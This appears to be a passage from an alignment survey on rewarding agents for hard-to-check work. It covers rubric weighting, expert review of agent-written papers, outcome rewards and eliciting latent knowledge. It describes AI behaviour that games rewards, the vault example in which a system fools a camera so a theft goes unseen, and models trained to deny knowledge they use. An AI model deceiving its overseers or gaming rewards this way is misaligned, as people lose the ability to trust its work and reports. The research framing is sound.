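Most fuzzy tasks have some checkable parts. A program can confirm that a report's sources exist and that its totals add up, even if nobody can prove that its argument is good. Adding these checks to the reward can make the work worse, even though each check is accurate.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to write a report. It spends x hours on the facts and 10 − x on the argument. The quality of each part is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour helps less than the last. The user cares twice as much about the argument as about the facts, so the report is worth √x + 2√(10 − x) to them. If the reward gives the facts a weight of a and the argument a weight of b, the agent gets the highest reward by dividing its time between them in the ratio a² to b².

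| Weights in the reward (facts : argument) | Hours on facts | Hours on argument | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 2, as the user would want | 2 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 1 : 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 3 : 1 | 9 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1 : 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |

A developer might start with equal weights and then add an accurate fact-checker that triples the weight on facts. If the agent responds by moving four hours from the argument to the facts, its score under the new reward rises from 8.9 to 10. The value of the report falls from 6.7 to 5.0, even though all the checks were accurate and the agent hid nothing.

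The loss depends on the two parts competing for time, so it would be smaller if checking the facts also improved the argument. A pass mark for the facts can also limit the loss. If the facts only have to reach the standard that two hours of work achieves, the agent gains nothing by spending a third hour on them and can spend the remaining time on the argument, provided that something still rewards the argument.

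Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed a shift of this kind in training. They sorted the criteria for chat responses into five areas, including factual reliability and communication style. The total rubric score rose throughout, but the score for communication style stagnated, and scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The model was listing redundant or irrelevant material to satisfy more of the other criteria. The areas that improved carried much more weight than the others.

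Their remedy calculates each response's GRPO advantage separately in every area, then uses the average over the areas that the rubric covers to update the model. An area with two criteria then counts as much as one with twelve. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average late-training score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 67.4 to 72.5, while the better of two versions of rubric dropout reached 69.5. On medical questions, where the weights were already more even, the gain was 1.9 points, about the same as the 1.8 and 1.6 points gained with dropout.

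The total rubric score grew about as fast as before, so the improvement came from spreading the effort differently. But equal weights may not be right, and an area with no criteria still doesn't affect the score. Xia and colleagues therefore also tried adding a score from a model of people's overall preferences, after removing the part the rubric already explained. This covers more of what people care about, but it also brings back the overall impressions that rubrics were meant to replace.

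### Paying experts to read the whole thing

Kirgis and colleagues show what a thorough expert check of a fuzzy task involves. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS.

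The agents did all the engineering, from searching the literature and repairing their computing environments to running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce every result. A reward for these things would have been close to its maximum, although a page-count check would have shown that both their papers exceeded the limit. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

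The researchers read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, so the agents weren't gaming appearances. If anything, they gave up attractive claims too readily. The case shows that an honest agent can complete every checkable part of a task and still fail, and that people with deep knowledge of the question can recognise the failure.

The agents consulted several AI reviewing tools, which were cheaper but less useful. The tools raised many of the same objections but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. One tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it could have recognised a good one.

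Such reviews take days of a specialist's time, so the study covers only two papers. The reviewers also had a preferred approach of their own and knew that an AI had written the work. They were co-authors of the study, whose core team includes known sceptics of imminent runaway AI progress. They were highly confident, though, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar faults.

When experts disagree as often as the NeurIPS committees did, the earlier audit arithmetic needs a correction, because a sample of audits then measures expert opinion, which may differ from the truth. Assigning several reviewers to each paper would average out their chance disagreements, but it would take several times as much work and would not remove errors they share.

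### Waiting for the outcome

The outcomes of plans and forecasts often become known eventually, so a developer could record an agent's advice, wait, and reward whatever worked. This avoids relying on anyone's judgement of how the advice looked, but the reward may come years after the model has gone out of use.

Outcomes are also noisy, since luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. Suppose one agent's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. A developer would need nearly 400 outcomes from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many is feasible for forecasts of next week's sales, but it isn't practical for 30-year water plans.

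One compromise is to reward early signs of success, such as finishing the first stage of a project on schedule. This shifts effort toward the checkable parts of the task, as the fact-checker did. For example, an agent can meet an early deadline by postponing the difficult work.

### Asking the system what it knows

An AI system may have information showing that its work is bad. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that in some cases the only satisfactory solution is to get the system to report this information. In their example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and put a picture in front of the camera.

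The authors recommend using many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that deceives every sensor. However, to predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. So they propose training a reporter, an added component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

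People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

The reporter and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. The two also give different answers when the system finds a plan that fools people, which is when the developer needs the reporter. The same problem would arise if someone asked the water-planning agent whether its assumption was sound.

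Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Researchers have since shown that models often contain more accurate information than they state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations have recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. Other methods train a separate decoder to put activations into words, while *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona within the model to report on it. *MechELK* (2026) claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive.

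In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it finish. The approach in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is instead to tell the model during training how good the oversight of each example is, in the hope that it will later behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching.

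Researchers can score these methods only on questions whose answers they know, so the tests use facts that people can check or have planted. Success on these tests is encouraging, but a human simulator could also do well on many of the questions. Researchers could make the test harder by hiding the answers from whoever trains the reporter, as Kenton and colleagues hid them from the judge. That would show whether honesty extends somewhat beyond what the trainers can check, but not how far.

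Eliciting a system's knowledge also helps only if the system has the relevant knowledge. It could expose a flaw in a proof that the system has found, but it can't settle whether an essay is good when readers want different things, or whether a 30-year plan will work when the system can't predict the outcome either.

### The case for sampled expert judgement

On the opposing view, developers don't need access to what a model knows for many practical tasks, because experts can judge a sample of its work well enough. Moya and colleagues' audit correction gives this view some support, since it needs verdicts on only some responses and no account of what the model knows. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no difficulty recognising bad research.

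Supporters of elicitation can accept all of this for today's ordinary work. The disagreement is about errors that survive a full expert review. Moya and colleagues assume that an audit reveals the truth. If it doesn't, auditing a larger sample adds more wrong labels of the same kind. Christiano and colleagues prepare for this worst case but leave open how soon or how often it will occur.

A developer can partly test which situation applies by asking new experts, with more time and different expertise, to review work that earlier experts approved. If the new experts often overturn the approvals, the original reviews were too weak to train on. If they rarely do, the original reviews are probably adequate, unless both groups missed the same problems.
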